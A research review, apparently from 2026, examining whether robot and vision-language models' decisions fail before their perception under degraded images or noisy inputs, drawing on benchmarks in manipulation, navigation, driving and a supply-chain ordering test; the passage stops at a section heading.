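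A high score on LIBERO doesn't prove that a policy recognises what is in its camera images, because the scenes change little between training and testing. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a model with no robot pre-training reached 97.4% after fine-tuning on LIBERO, matching models with extensive pre-training. On CALVIN, a benchmark that tests policies in an unfamiliar environment, the same model completed fewer tasks in a row than the pre-trained ones. A policy that has partly memorised its movements could do well on clean LIBERO images and then fail for reasons that have little to do with poor visual perception.

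### Black lines across the picture

In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) report the most severe drop in performance. They tested π0.5 and a smaller model, SmolVLA, on LIBERO-10 with five kinds of image damage. One kind was black horizontal lines at random positions, like a fault in a video signal, covering either 20% or 50% of the image. They also trained a separate network to repair each image before it reached the policy.

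| Images | π0.5 | π0.5 with repair | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 90% | 89% | 43% | 33% |
| Lines over 50% | 2% | 87% | 0% | 3% |
| Lines over 20% | 62% | 89% | 1% | 15% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Water drops on the lens | 68% | 87% | 11% | 15% |
| Random pixel noise | 87% | 79% | 13% | 4% |

The researchers recorded one successful run of each task, damaged the frames and trained the repair network to reproduce the originals. They trained a second network to tell repaired images from real ones, which discouraged blurry repairs. They did not retrain π0.5, so its recovery from 2% to 87% shows that it could still do the tasks when it received images close to those it was trained on.

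It is less clear whether the striped images still contained everything π0.5 needed. Half of each picture was intact, and a bowl would often have been visible in strips between the lines. The repair network may have put that information into a form π0.5 could use. But it had trained on the same ten tasks and the same kinds of damage, so it may also have filled the gaps using what it learned in training. The result with the black square makes this more plausible. A frame contains no information about what is behind the square, yet repair raised success from 65% to 89%. The network must have used the surroundings, what it had learned about these tasks, or both. Testing it on unfamiliar tasks would show how much the repair depended on that training.

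The recovery also doesn't show which part of π0.5 failed, because repairing the image would fix either of two possible problems. The lines may have stopped the model from recognising the bowl, or it may have recognised the bowl and moved badly anyway.

On LIBERO-10, repair helped SmolVLA much less and lowered its success on undamaged images by ten points. On Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks, repair helped SmolVLA with every kind of damage but lowered its success on undamaged images from 58% to 47%. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues attribute this to smaller models being more sensitive to the slight changes that repair introduces. They suggest turning on the repair network only when the system detects damage. That would also make sense for π0.5, since repair made it worse under pixel noise.

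### Failures with perfectly sharp images

For most VLAs, some other changes cause bigger problems than damaged pixels. Fei and colleagues tested ten models, some of them variants of one another, under seven types of change to the LIBERO tasks. The table gives the average drop in success rate across all ten models and the success rates of three of them.

| Change | Average loss (points) | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA |
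|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 62 | 15.8% | 59.7% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 6.6% | 37.2% | 50.3% |
| "Sensor noise" | 40 | 79.4% | 76.7% | 25.3% |
| Objects added or moved | 30 | 70.4% | 77.1% | 34.3% |
| Lighting | 30 | 79.6% | 85.8% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 61.0% | 81.5% | 71.8% |
| Background textures | 23 | 78.5% | 92.4% | 80.0% |

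The two changes that hurt most leave the image as sharp as before. If the camera moves a little to one side, "the bowl is next to the plate" is still correct, but the bowl appears at a different place in the picture. A policy that has linked places in the picture to movements will then reach for the wrong spot. However, some of the camera changes were large, either putting the camera at twice its usual distance or swinging it far around the scene.

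A second camera helps. With the fixed camera blacked out but the robot's wrist camera still working, three models succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. With both blacked out, success fell almost to zero. Under "sensor noise", a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded in 51.4% of attempts, compared with 76.7% for the version with one.

Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes and images, using different noise settings from those in the test. Success under "sensor noise" rose from 78.6% to 89.3%, more than half of the way back to the model's 97.6% on the original tasks. The test images were just as damaged as before, which suggests that much of the original loss came from the model's unfamiliarity with such images rather than from missing information.

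### How the same policy can score 2% and 87%

π0's 79.4% under "sensor noise" seems hard to square with π0.5's 2% under black lines. But the two numbers come from different models, and Fei and colleagues did not test π0.5. Their "sensor noise" also includes no black lines and no random pixel noise. It consists of motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, fog and the distortion of textured glass, and the score averages five strengths of each.

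A newer benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), separates the effects of different types and strengths of damage on π0.5 itself. It tested seven VLAs on all 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, for a total of 13,200 disturbed runs per model. π0.5 succeeded in 97% of undisturbed runs. The table shows its success with six kinds of image damage.

| Damage | Mild | Medium | Strong |
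|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | 74.0% | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| JPEG compression | 74.5% | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Splashes on the lens | 70.5% | 66.0% | 53.5% |
| Opaque patch over part of the image | 62.0% | 45.0% | 21.5% |
| Motion blur | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| Defocus blur | 72.5% | 27.0% | 0.0% |

Strong blur therefore does about as much harm as lines over half the image, while making pixel noise stronger makes little difference. Averaging scores across strengths hides these patterns. π0.5's three motion-blur scores average 33%, although the policy usually succeeds with mild blur and almost never with strong blur.

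Part of the contrast may come from how networks combine neighbouring pixels. Random noise makes some pixels too bright and others too dark, so the errors partly cancel out when the pixels are averaged. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.20, which averaging over a patch of 14 by 14 pixels would reduce to 0.20/√196, or about 0.014. Averaging can't restore the edges that blur removes or remove the false edges that black lines add.

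Some policies tolerate pixel noise poorly, though. With the same noise, π0.5 lost three points on LIBERO-10 and SmolVLA lost 30. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 made ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions, fail every attempt at a task it otherwise always completed. The effect of blur also varies widely. In Chen and colleagues' tests, even mild motion blur cut UniVLA's success from 79% to 4%, while TBD-VLA's stayed at around 65% at every blur strength.

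The ten visual disturbances cut the seven models' success rates from 79–97% to 31–61%. Averaged across all 22 disturbances, including reworded instructions, delayed commands and others that don't affect the images, success rates fell to 40–63%.

About 20 points of these losses may come from some other difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. Saving an image as a JPEG at quality 90 barely changes it, yet π0.5's success was more than 20 points lower with such images than without any disturbance. All 22 disturbances, at their mildest, left π0.5's success between 60% and 76%. Adding one irrelevant object to the scene gave 75.5%, while adding five, which should be harder, gave 93%. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues' tests also suggest another cause, since π0.5 lost only three points in them under apparently much stronger pixel noise. The changes from mild to strong disturbance are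 probably more reliable than the initial drop, because they compare disturbed runs with each other.

### Noise in the movements themselves

Guo and colleagues tested VLAs under 17 disturbances and concluded that action is "the most fragile modality". This finding is about noise that the researchers added to the robot's commands after the policy had produced them, so it isn't direct evidence that decisions are more fragile than perception. The policy could have seen the scene clearly and chosen a good movement, which the noise then changed before the arm carried it out.

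Adding noise equal to 2.5% of the commands' range to π0's commands cut its success rate to 52.4%, and 5% noise made it fail completely. Guo and colleagues attribute this to errors growing in a closed loop. They found the models more robust to disturbed inputs, and noisy images caused serious trouble only at high noise levels. This is mild evidence against the idea that noisy images quickly ruin decisions.

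The ranking depends on how the testers set the scales. Guo and colleagues express every disturbance as a percentage of the largest allowed value, but 5% of a motor command need not be equivalent to 5% of a pixel's brightness. Chen and colleagues used different disturbances and strengths and got a different ranking. On average, their models kept 60.8% of their normal success when the commands were disturbed and 55.4% when the images were.

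### Robots that find their way around

Mobile robots can sometimes tolerate errors that would ruin a grasp, because a robot that drifts to one side of a corridor can still reach the kitchen. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven simulated navigation agents with degraded colour-camera images. Defocus, lens flare and spatter lowered success by only 6–7% on average. Low light combined with sensor noise was much worse for agents that relied on the colour camera alone, lowering success by about 29% for NaVid and 31% for PSL.

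Agents that also used a depth sensor generally did better. When the colour image sometimes went black, success fell by 22% to 27% for the three agents without depth, by 15% for one agent with depth, and not at all for another. VLFM builds a map from depth readings and uses a pre-trained VLM to choose where to explore. Low light changed its success by a couple of points at most. The agents differ in many other ways, so the depth sensor may not fully explain these results.

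Success rates also understate the harm. Even when agents reached their goals with damaged images, they usually took longer routes. Their decisions were worse, but feedback along the way gave them enough chances to recover.

### What the models encode but do not use

Most of these studies don't report how well the model describes the same degraded images, so they show that a robot's actions can be fragile, but not that its actions are more fragile than its descriptions. A policy that fails on a blurred image may have been unable to recognise anything in it.

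VLAs usually produce no descriptions, so researchers sometimes look for the equivalent in their internal activity. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the numbers inside a network. Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 several kinds of prompt, including the correct instruction, an empty prompt and an instruction not to do the task. A probe could identify the kind of prompt with 99.3% accuracy, but π0.5 still did the task in 29 of 30 runs when instructed not to.

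This looks like a knowing-doing gap, but the probe shows only that the network distinguishes between kinds of wording, not that it represents what "do not" means or which objects are in front of the robot. π0.5 also makes some use of its prompt. With an empty prompt, its success fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on one LIBERO suite and from 92.6% to 5.8% on another, where the scene gives fewer clues about which task to do. It seems to need an instruction to start the right task, but it makes little use of the details. Changing the object's name in the instruction had no statistically significant effect on where the gripper ended up. Fei and colleagues saw something similar when they asked for the butter and the robot fetched the alphabet soup, as it had in the original task.

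Another experiment suggests that the movements come from activity in the policy's action expert. Grant and colleagues recorded this activity in π0.5 during one task, then copied it into the network while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of cases with a clear result, the robot followed the movements of the recorded task. Copying in random activity of the same strength had no such effect. In a test with a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded position, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials.

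The action expert's activity thus seems to specify places in the workspace rather than objects to find. But without the copied activity, the same arm reached for the object in its new position, so the policy doesn't seem to ignore its camera images normally. In the real-robot tests in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, however, π0.5 reached for remembered positions without any copied activity, after fine-tuning on just 100 demonstrations. Copying was also much less effective in two other models, overriding the new task in 52.1% of cases for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

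These experiments used undamaged images, so they don't directly test the effects of noise. They also don't establish where the failures begin. Huang and colleagues attribute π0.5's failures on moved objects to changes in the image encoder during fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues reply that the fault must lie later, in the action pathway, because their probes can read more than 99% of the relevant information. But for π0.5, that figure refers to identifying the kind of prompt, and a network can encode that perfectly while encoding the wrong location for the soup. A better test would probe for the object's identity and position on the same damaged frames where the policy fails.

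Robot training may also weaken a model's ability to plan. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* further trained a small VLM on a mixture of robot data and questions about images. The model's score on RefSpatial, which tests whether a model can point to the right place in an image, rose from 6.0 to 29.5. Its score on EgoPlan-Bench2, which tests planning over several steps, fell from 33.38 to 31.95. The paper concludes that control takes up capacity the model needs for planning. But the 1.4-point loss is small, and it was measured on a VLM answering questions about undamaged images, not on a finished policy controlling a robot.

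The same paper then replaced the model's detailed view with a single image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is the closest it comes to degrading the input. The pointing score fell from 29.5 to 7.5, while the planning scores stayed the same to two decimal places in all four categories of question. Such an exact match means the coarser image may never have reached the planning test. If it did, the result is the opposite of decisions failing first.

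## When one model describes and plans from the same degraded image, which fails first?

Few robot policies produce descriptions, so the most direct tests use VLMs, which can both describe and plan. In most of these tests, damaging the image harms planning answers no more than it harms descriptions, and sometimes less. This seems to count against the idea that decisions are more fragile, but several of the tests suggest that models often plan without using the image, and damaging the image can't affect those plans.

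### Pointing, describing and planning

Wu and colleagues tested 16 VLMs on 7,183 questions about scenes a robot might meet. They sorted the visual difficulties into four groups: materials such as glass and mirrors, unusual viewpoints, bad lighting, and geometry, which includes clutter and objects hidden behind others. Some questions test grounding, such as pointing to an object or to a free spot where the robot could put it down. The rest are multiple-choice questions about where objects are, what state they are in, or what the robot should do.

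Grounding and spatial answers were generally least accurate when the difficulty was geometric. Planning answers followed a different pattern, with several models doing relatively well in cluttered or partly hidden scenes and worse with difficult materials or viewpoints.

Choosing a plan in words may take less information from the image than locating the object. If a towel covers half of a cup, a model can still choose "pick up the cup" from a list of options while pointing to the wrong part of the table. A robot arm would also need the right location, so the multiple-choice answer covers only part of the decision.

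The grounding scores also depend on a very narrow tolerance. Half of each score comes from boxes the model draws around objects, and a box counts only if it overlaps the true one by at least 95%. Of GPT-5.5's boxes, 80.3% overlapped the true box by at least 50%, but only 15.0% did so by at least 95%.

Without scores on clean images for each task, we can't tell which ability declined more. All 16 models scored higher on planning than on the state of objects, but the planning questions may have been easier from the start. Comparisons between types of difficulty have a similar problem because only 2,596 of the items use edited versions of clean images. The rest use other photographs, so the cluttered scenes may have come with harder pointing questions.

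Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's planning score is hard to believe. It answered 99.8% of the 821 planning questions correctly, but only 71.9% of the spatial questions and 68.6% of those about the state of objects. The newer Qwen3.6-27B scored 68.8% on planning. Because the images were chosen for their difficulty, a score this high suggests that Qwen3-VL could pick the right options from their wording or had seen the questions in training. Asking the same questions without images would help show whether it relied on them.

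The test also cut off every answer at 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, which leaves little room for reasoning. The limit could hold back planning in particular and may have affected some models more than others. GPT-5.5 had the best spatial score of all 16 models (80.3%) and the worst score on the state of objects (38.9%). Poor perception alone is unlikely to produce such an uneven result.

On the edited images that have a clean counterpart, the Qwen3-VL models' accuracy fell from 51.0% to 35.5%, while the InternVL3.5 models' accuracy went from 10.0% to 9.9%. The small drop for InternVL3.5 is weak evidence of robustness, because its accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall.

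Wu and colleagues also tried repairing the images. In their method, StressDART, a VLM identifies the main problem with an image, an image-editing model corrects it, and the VLM then receives both versions. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B from 43.2% to 49.0%, and nearly all of the gain remained when the VLM received only the repaired image. The test favoured the method because the editing model that made the repairs, Qwen-Image-Edit, had also produced some of the damaged images. The repairs sometimes changed important details and turned right answers into wrong ones. The published gain is for all the tasks combined, so it doesn't show whether planning benefited more than description.

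### Naming an obstacle and getting past it

The navigation test by Hu and colleagues comes closer to real movement. Of the seven models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the largest share of correct names with failed routes, at 23.3%.

The full results suggest that whether a model named an obstacle correctly had little to do with whether its route succeeded. The table gives each model's route success rate for obstacles it named correctly and for those it did not, calculated from the four outcomes that Hu and colleagues report.

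| Model | Obstacle named correctly | Route succeeds, name right | Route succeeds, name wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45% | 64% | 61% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 39% | 68% | 61% |
| Idefics3-8B | 25% | 59% | 54% |
| Molmo2-8B | 14% | 33% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 21% | 21% | 26% |

A correct name raised the chance of success by at most seven points, and for Llama-3.2-11B, routes succeeded slightly more often when the name was wrong. The test's design may explain this. The success rates match those for a simulated drone, and in 71% of cases the obstacle doesn't matter at the height where the drone flies. The route prompt also gives the numerical positions of the goal and the obstacle, and the side on which to pass, so a model could plan a route without using the images.

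Qwen2.5-VL-3B seems to have had trouble producing any sensible movements. It turned an average of 20° per step, while no other model averaged more than 1.3°. In 97% of its failed routes it avoided the obstacle but never reached the goal. Hu and colleagues add that a model may fail by ignoring the particular user's needs.

Newer models can be much better at producing routes. In a sample of 200 drone routes, Gemini 3.6 succeeded on 90.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 12.5%.

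The scenes include night-time and poor visibility, but Hu and colleagues break down the results by lighting only for a score that combines written directions with movements. InternVL3.5-8B scored 0.433 by day, 0.420 at night and 0.368 at dusk. Qwen3-VL-8B scored slightly higher at night than by day. The scenes also differ between lighting conditions, so these figures are weak evidence of how darkness affects either output.

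### Perception questions and exam questions

A related question is whether answers become more fragile when the model has to reason about what it perceives. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) degrades the images in two sets of questions, MMBench, which depends heavily on what is in the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which consists of professional-level exam questions with ten possible answers each. Neither set tests decisions about what to do, so the comparison is only a rough guide to planning.

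The researchers applied 49 kinds of change to the images, most of them at three strengths, giving 133 settings. Scores fell more on the perception questions, measured in percentage points. At the worst setting, each of the nine main models lost between 26 and 34 points on MMBench and between 6 and 15 on MMMU-Pro. Flipping the image upside down lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points on MMBench and 4.2 on MMMU-Pro.

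However, the models also had less to lose on MMMU-Pro. Taking the image away altogether lowered their accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide the loss from damage by the loss from having no image:

relative loss = (clean accuracy − accuracy with damage) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without an image)

A relative loss of 100% means the damaged image was no more useful than no image. Mild glass blur, which mimics the distortion of textured glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points on MMBench, or about 17% of what the image contributed, and by 5.5 points on MMMU-Pro, or about 45%. Averaged over all settings and the nine models, the relative loss was 5.5% on MMBench and 8.2% on MMMU-Pro. Image damage therefore seems to lower scores on reasoning questions by fewer points, but by a larger share of what the image contributed.

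The ratio becomes unstable when the image contributes very little. The image added only 7.1 points to Qwen3-VL-4B's score on MMMU-Pro, and the model's average relative loss there was −6.8%, an apparent gain of half a point, or two or three of the 532 questions. The ratio also doesn't reverse the order for every kind of damage. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench and 1.4 on MMMU-Pro, which is about 22% and 12% of the image's contribution.

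The damage most obvious to people was not always the most harmful. Severe darkening of MMBench images lowered scores by only 1.6 points, a fifth of the loss from mild glass blur. The most harmful changes tended to disturb shapes and positions, which also matter a great deal when choosing a movement.

### Driving with damaged cameras

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested the descriptions and decisions of 12 VLMs with clean images, degraded images and no image. They asked the models 1,261 questions about 200 moments of driving. The 15 kinds of degradation included snow, darkness, water on the lens, motion blur and cameras that had gone black.

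Perception questions are about the important objects in the scene and how they are moving. Prediction questions are about what those objects will do next. Planning questions cover what the car should do, or which of its actions could cause a collision. In behaviour questions, the model chooses the car's steering and speed from four options. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, graded the answers out of 100 using separate criteria for each task. The table gives scores for clean images, damaged images and no image, in that order.

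| | Perception | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 47.67 / 38.32 / – | – | 69.51 / 54.09 / – |
| GPT-4o | 35.37 / 35.25 / 36.48 | 75.75 / 75.36 / 73.21 | 45.40 / 44.33 / 50.03 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.36 / 32.68 / 33.60 | 53.27 / 55.25 / 34.56 | 54.58 / 40.78 / 20.14 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24.15 / 19.62 / 13.86 | 45.27 / 44.36 / 27.58 | 48.16 / 39.44 / 11.92 |
| Phi-3.5 | 27.52 / 27.51 / 28.26 | 31.91 / 28.36 / 46.30 | 37.89 / 49.13 / 39.16 |
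| Qwen2-VL-72B | 30.13 / 26.92 / 17.70 | 61.30 / 63.07 / 53.35 | 51.26 / 49.78 / 39.46 |

Damaging the images barely changed GPT-4o's scores on perception or planning. Across all 12 models, it lowered the average perception score by 0.7 points and raised the average planning score by 0.2. Seven of the models scored slightly higher on planning with damaged images. The largest average loss, 2.9 points, was on prediction, but that average comes from only 61 questions.

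The behaviour scores give more support to the idea that decisions fail first. InternVL2 lost 13.8 points on behaviour while its perception score rose slightly. LLaVA-NeXT lost 8.7 points on behaviour and 4.5 on perception, although each loss was a little under a fifth of the model's score on clean images. Eight of the 12 models lost more points on behaviour than on perception, mostly by small margins. But Phi-3.5 gained 11.2 points on behaviour when the images were damaged, so the average loss of 1.6 points on behaviour is weak evidence of a general pattern.

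The damage was serious enough to lower people's scores by 20% on perception and 22% on behaviour, a similar proportion for both. The losses in points (9.4 and 15.4) aren't directly comparable, because a point means something different in each task. With clean images, people chose the right answer to 93.3% of the perception questions but scored only 47.67, at least partly because the grader rewarded explanations and they gave none. On behaviour, they chose the right answer 69.5% of the time and scored 69.51. If their accuracy fell in proportion to their scores, they lost about 18 percentage points of accuracy on perception and 15 on behaviour.

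### When a steady plan doesn't depend on the image

GPT-4o kept 97% of its planning score when it received no image, so its plans must have scored well without any view of the traffic. General advice, such as keeping a safe distance, suits most driving scenes. The questions also contain clues. If one asks about an object near the centre of the front camera's image, that object is probably a vehicle driving ahead.

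Xie and colleagues started from a dataset in which "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of behaviour questions. A model could score well by always giving that answer, so they selected a more balanced set. They also favoured cases that GPT-4o could interpret correctly from a single frame, which may inflate that model's scores.

Multiple-choice accuracy shows the problem more clearly because explanations don't affect the score. Without an image, Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on perception but rose from 23.0% to 36.5% on behaviour. Phi-3 followed the same pattern, falling from 54.5% to 17.5% on perception and rising from 26.5% to 30.0% on behaviour. These models seem to have used the images to describe the traffic but not to choose what the car should do. If so, noise could harm only the descriptions. GPT-4o chose the right behaviour 25.5% of the time with clean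 images, about what guessing among four options would achieve, so noise could hardly lower its accuracy.

Some of the plans that held up under noise did depend on having an image, however. Without one, InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT, Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-7B lost 13 to 19 points on planning, while damaged images changed their planning scores by less than 2.5 points in either direction. This is better evidence that planning can withstand noise, though models may also lose points without an image because they decline to answer.

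Even then, a plan that stays the same as the image degrades is not always a good one. A careful driver whose cameras failed would slow down or stop, just as the agent in the tiger problem listens again before opening a door. Scoring plans against the right answer for the clear scene gives little credit for that caution.

A model can also make the right decision for a bad reason. In an example with motion blur, GPT-4o scored 0 for describing how another vehicle was moving, 87 for its answer about which actions could cause a collision, and 100 for correctly predicting that its own car was driving fast. Xie and colleagues suggest that it took the blur as a sign of speed.

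Systems that have to locate objects exactly can't rely as much on general knowledge, so their accuracy drops when images are damaged. In the conference version of the study, Xie and colleagues also tested BEVFormer, which estimates the three-dimensional positions of nearby objects from camera images. Its score on a standard detection measure fell from 51.71 with clean images to 30.64 with damaged ones, then rose to 35.44 when InternVL2 identified the damage and chose a repair tool. This suggests that the VLMs' perception scores stayed steady partly because the questions were easy, since the same kinds of damage can destroy much of the information about where things are.

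### Models seldom mention the damage unless asked

A model that noticed a damaged image could lower its confidence and choose a safer action, but the models that Xie and colleagues tested seldom mentioned the damage on their own. In one published example with water across the lens, most answers listed traffic lights and pedestrians that were not visible. When camera frames were missing, LLaVA-NeXT and the driving model DriveLM described objects that were not in the images they received. The descriptions therefore revealed the damage no better than the plans did.

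The researchers then mentioned the damage in the question, for example by asking about important objects "in the snowy day". This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on perception questions by an average of 8 points and LLaVA-NeXT's by almost 20. The models' answers became more uncertain, and some models responded that they could not determine how an object was moving. The models may have detected the damage all along. But mentioning a crashed camera in the question can also make a model's answers more uncertain, whether or not it had detected any damage.

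A separate test, in which the models had to identify the damage, gave more direct evidence. Their average accuracy ranged from 18% to 52%. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 recognised motion and zoom blur in 80% of cases, yet mentioning the damage hardly changed its answers about traffic. According to Xie and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image contained. Recognising the blur therefore made no difference to that answer.

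These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of images. But the same doubt can arise with models from 2025 and 2026, given the high planning scores on Wu and colleagues' difficult scenes.

### A driving planner that hardly needed its cameras

The driving questions ask for plans in words, but in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained VLMs to produce the path a car should follow. They found that the images made almost no difference to that path.

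The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 50,000 situations from recorded human driving. The model received camera images and text giving the car's current motion, recent path and navigation goal. It first wrote its reasoning, which described the scene and stated a decision such as slowing down, and then planned a path. They also trained versions that lacked some of these inputs or left out the written reasoning.

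The table shows scores out of 100 for the first three seconds of the planned path. The open-loop score compares the path with the human driver's. The closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows its plans while other road users repeat their recorded movements.

| Version of the planner | Open loop | Closed loop | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
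| No written reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| No written reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| No recent path | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| No recent path or current motion | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| No recent path, motion or goal | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Removing both the written reasoning and the images changed the scores by less than half a point. Removing the text about the car's motion and route lowered them by 38 points in open-loop tests and 13 in closed-loop tests. Results were similar for a second model, LLaVA-1.6, whose text-only version scored slightly higher than the version with images and reasoning.

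The short horizon probably helps explain this. Where a car will be in three seconds depends mostly on its speed and direction now, so a planner can score well by continuing the recent path. A ten-second plan through a junction would be harder to make without images.

Song and colleagues also damaged the images that the complete planner received in use. Random cropping and added noise lowered its closed-loop score from 92.38 to 90.79, while substituting images of a contradictory scene lowered it only to 92.27. If the plan had depended on what the images showed, the wrong scene should have done more harm than noisy images of the right one. When they replaced the decision in the model's written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the score was still 92.17, so the planned path did not follow from the written decision.

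These results could easily be mistaken for robustness to noise. A more informative experiment would degrade the images given to the version that receives no text about the car's motion, since that version has little other input. That version still scored 79.19 in the closed loop, compared with 36.99 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any training on driving.

Changes to training did not remove the dependence on text. OmniDrive, a driving model whose training includes questions about what would happen if the car acted differently, scored 92.47 in the closed loop with the text and 79.69 without it. Song and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further, rewarding accurate positions and speeds and the use of written reasoning, but its plans did not improve, and the text still determined them.

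The model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input contributes at each step, are consistent with the same explanation. In the final layer, images received 11.5% of the attention while the model wrote its reasoning, but only 1.8% while it planned the path. The text about the car's motion and route received 27.0% during planning. However, attention doesn't prove influence, since the written reasoning received 19.4% and replacing its decision hardly changed the plan.

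### A small error in the reported speed

If a planner depends on a few numbers, errors in those numbers should harm it. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a false sideways component to the car's reported velocity while leaving the images unchanged. They measured how far this moved the end of the planned path, and divided the result by the distance that the false velocity would have carried the car:

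relative deviation = distance the endpoint moved / (δ × speed × planning time)

Here δ is the size of the false component as a share of the car's speed. Suppose a car is travelling straight at 10 metres per second and δ is 0.1. The text then includes a false sideways speed of 1 metre per second, which would carry the car 3 metres sideways in three seconds. If the planned endpoint moves by those 3 metres, the relative deviation is 1, and the plan fully reflects the false number. The relative deviation is 0 if the false number has no effect on the plan.

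| False sideways share (δ) | Average movement of the endpoint | Relative deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 0.10 | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 0.30 | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

With a 2% error, the planned endpoint moved about as far as the false number would have carried the car. With a 10% error, it moved more than twice that far, almost 6 metres, which is more than the width of a traffic lane.

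In another test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a leftward path became a rightward one. The planned manoeuvre changed direction too, but in every case they inspected, the written reasoning still correctly supported the original direction.

Here the decision failed while the description held up, as the hypothesis predicts. But the researchers had corrupted the text about the car's motion, and the description apparently depended more on the images. The plan held up when they corrupted the images instead.

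A planner has some reason to rely on its reported speed, because images from a single moment show which way a car is pointing but not how fast it is drifting sideways. A cautious planner might still have detected that the new velocity disagreed with the recent path, and it should not have overreacted to the error. GPT-4o, without any training on this task, also described the car as driving straight while its planned path followed the false velocity. With a 10% error, the endpoint of its path moved by 2.55 metres on average, and its relative deviation was 1.35.

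## Do language-model agents act well on what they have correctly inferred?

Song and colleagues found that a driving model's planned path did not follow from the decision it had just written down. Other language-model agents, which choose actions such as placing an order or clicking a button, can show the same mismatch. They are easier to test because they can write down what they have inferred before they act. Most of the evidence comes from tests at a single noise level, which can show that agents act wrongly on correct beliefs (the knowing-doing gap) but not whether more noise would make this more common. Tests that do add noise usually record only whether the agent finished its task.

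### Six months of ordering stock

In the supply-chain test by Deb and Krishnan, a model orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. The importer starts with 80 units and sells about 20 a week. Shipping a unit through the Suez Canal costs about $4 and takes three weeks, while flying it in costs $15 and takes one. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in the warehouse or in transit costs $1 a week. An agent that notices trouble early can protect itself cheaply, but it can also spend more on protection than the trouble would have cost.

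Six hidden factors affect these costs: demand, the health of the cheapest supplier, freight prices, congestion at the port, the quality of deliveries and the state of the canal. Each moves at random between normal and troubled conditions, regardless of what the agent does. The agent sees only symptoms, some of them misleading. Waiting times at the port vary randomly by several days, and the supplier's scorecard always shows a grade better than the truth.

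Two reference policies face exactly the same events and the same noise as the model. The simple one ignores the symptoms and each week orders enough to bring its total stock, including units in transit, up to about 93. The other treats the task as a POMDP, updating its beliefs about the six factors from the same weekly report that the model receives. It then samples about 200 possible futures from those beliefs, works out what each of a short list of actions would cost in them, and takes the cheapest. Deb and Krishnan place each agent on a scale between the two policies:

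skill = (cost of simple policy − cost of agent) / (cost of simple policy − cost of Bayesian policy)

In one simulation, the simple policy cost $9,101, the Bayesian policy averaged $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Sonnet 5 therefore saved $562 compared with the simple policy, about a quarter of the $2,169 that the Bayesian policy saved by reading the symptoms, which gives it a skill score of 0.26. An agent that spends more than the simple policy gets a negative score. The table gives the results for 50 simulations per model. The skill figures exclude one simulation in which the simple policy cost less than the Bayesian one, which makes the score meaningless.

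| Model | Disruptions named | Average delay | Average skill | Median skill | Cheaper than simple policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

All four models named most of the disruptions, usually in the week they began, and the two with the lowest skill named them earliest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the simple policy in most simulations, but its average skill was negative because its costs were very high in a minority of them. Grok 4.5 did worse than the simple policy in most simulations.

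### Ordering too little and paying too much

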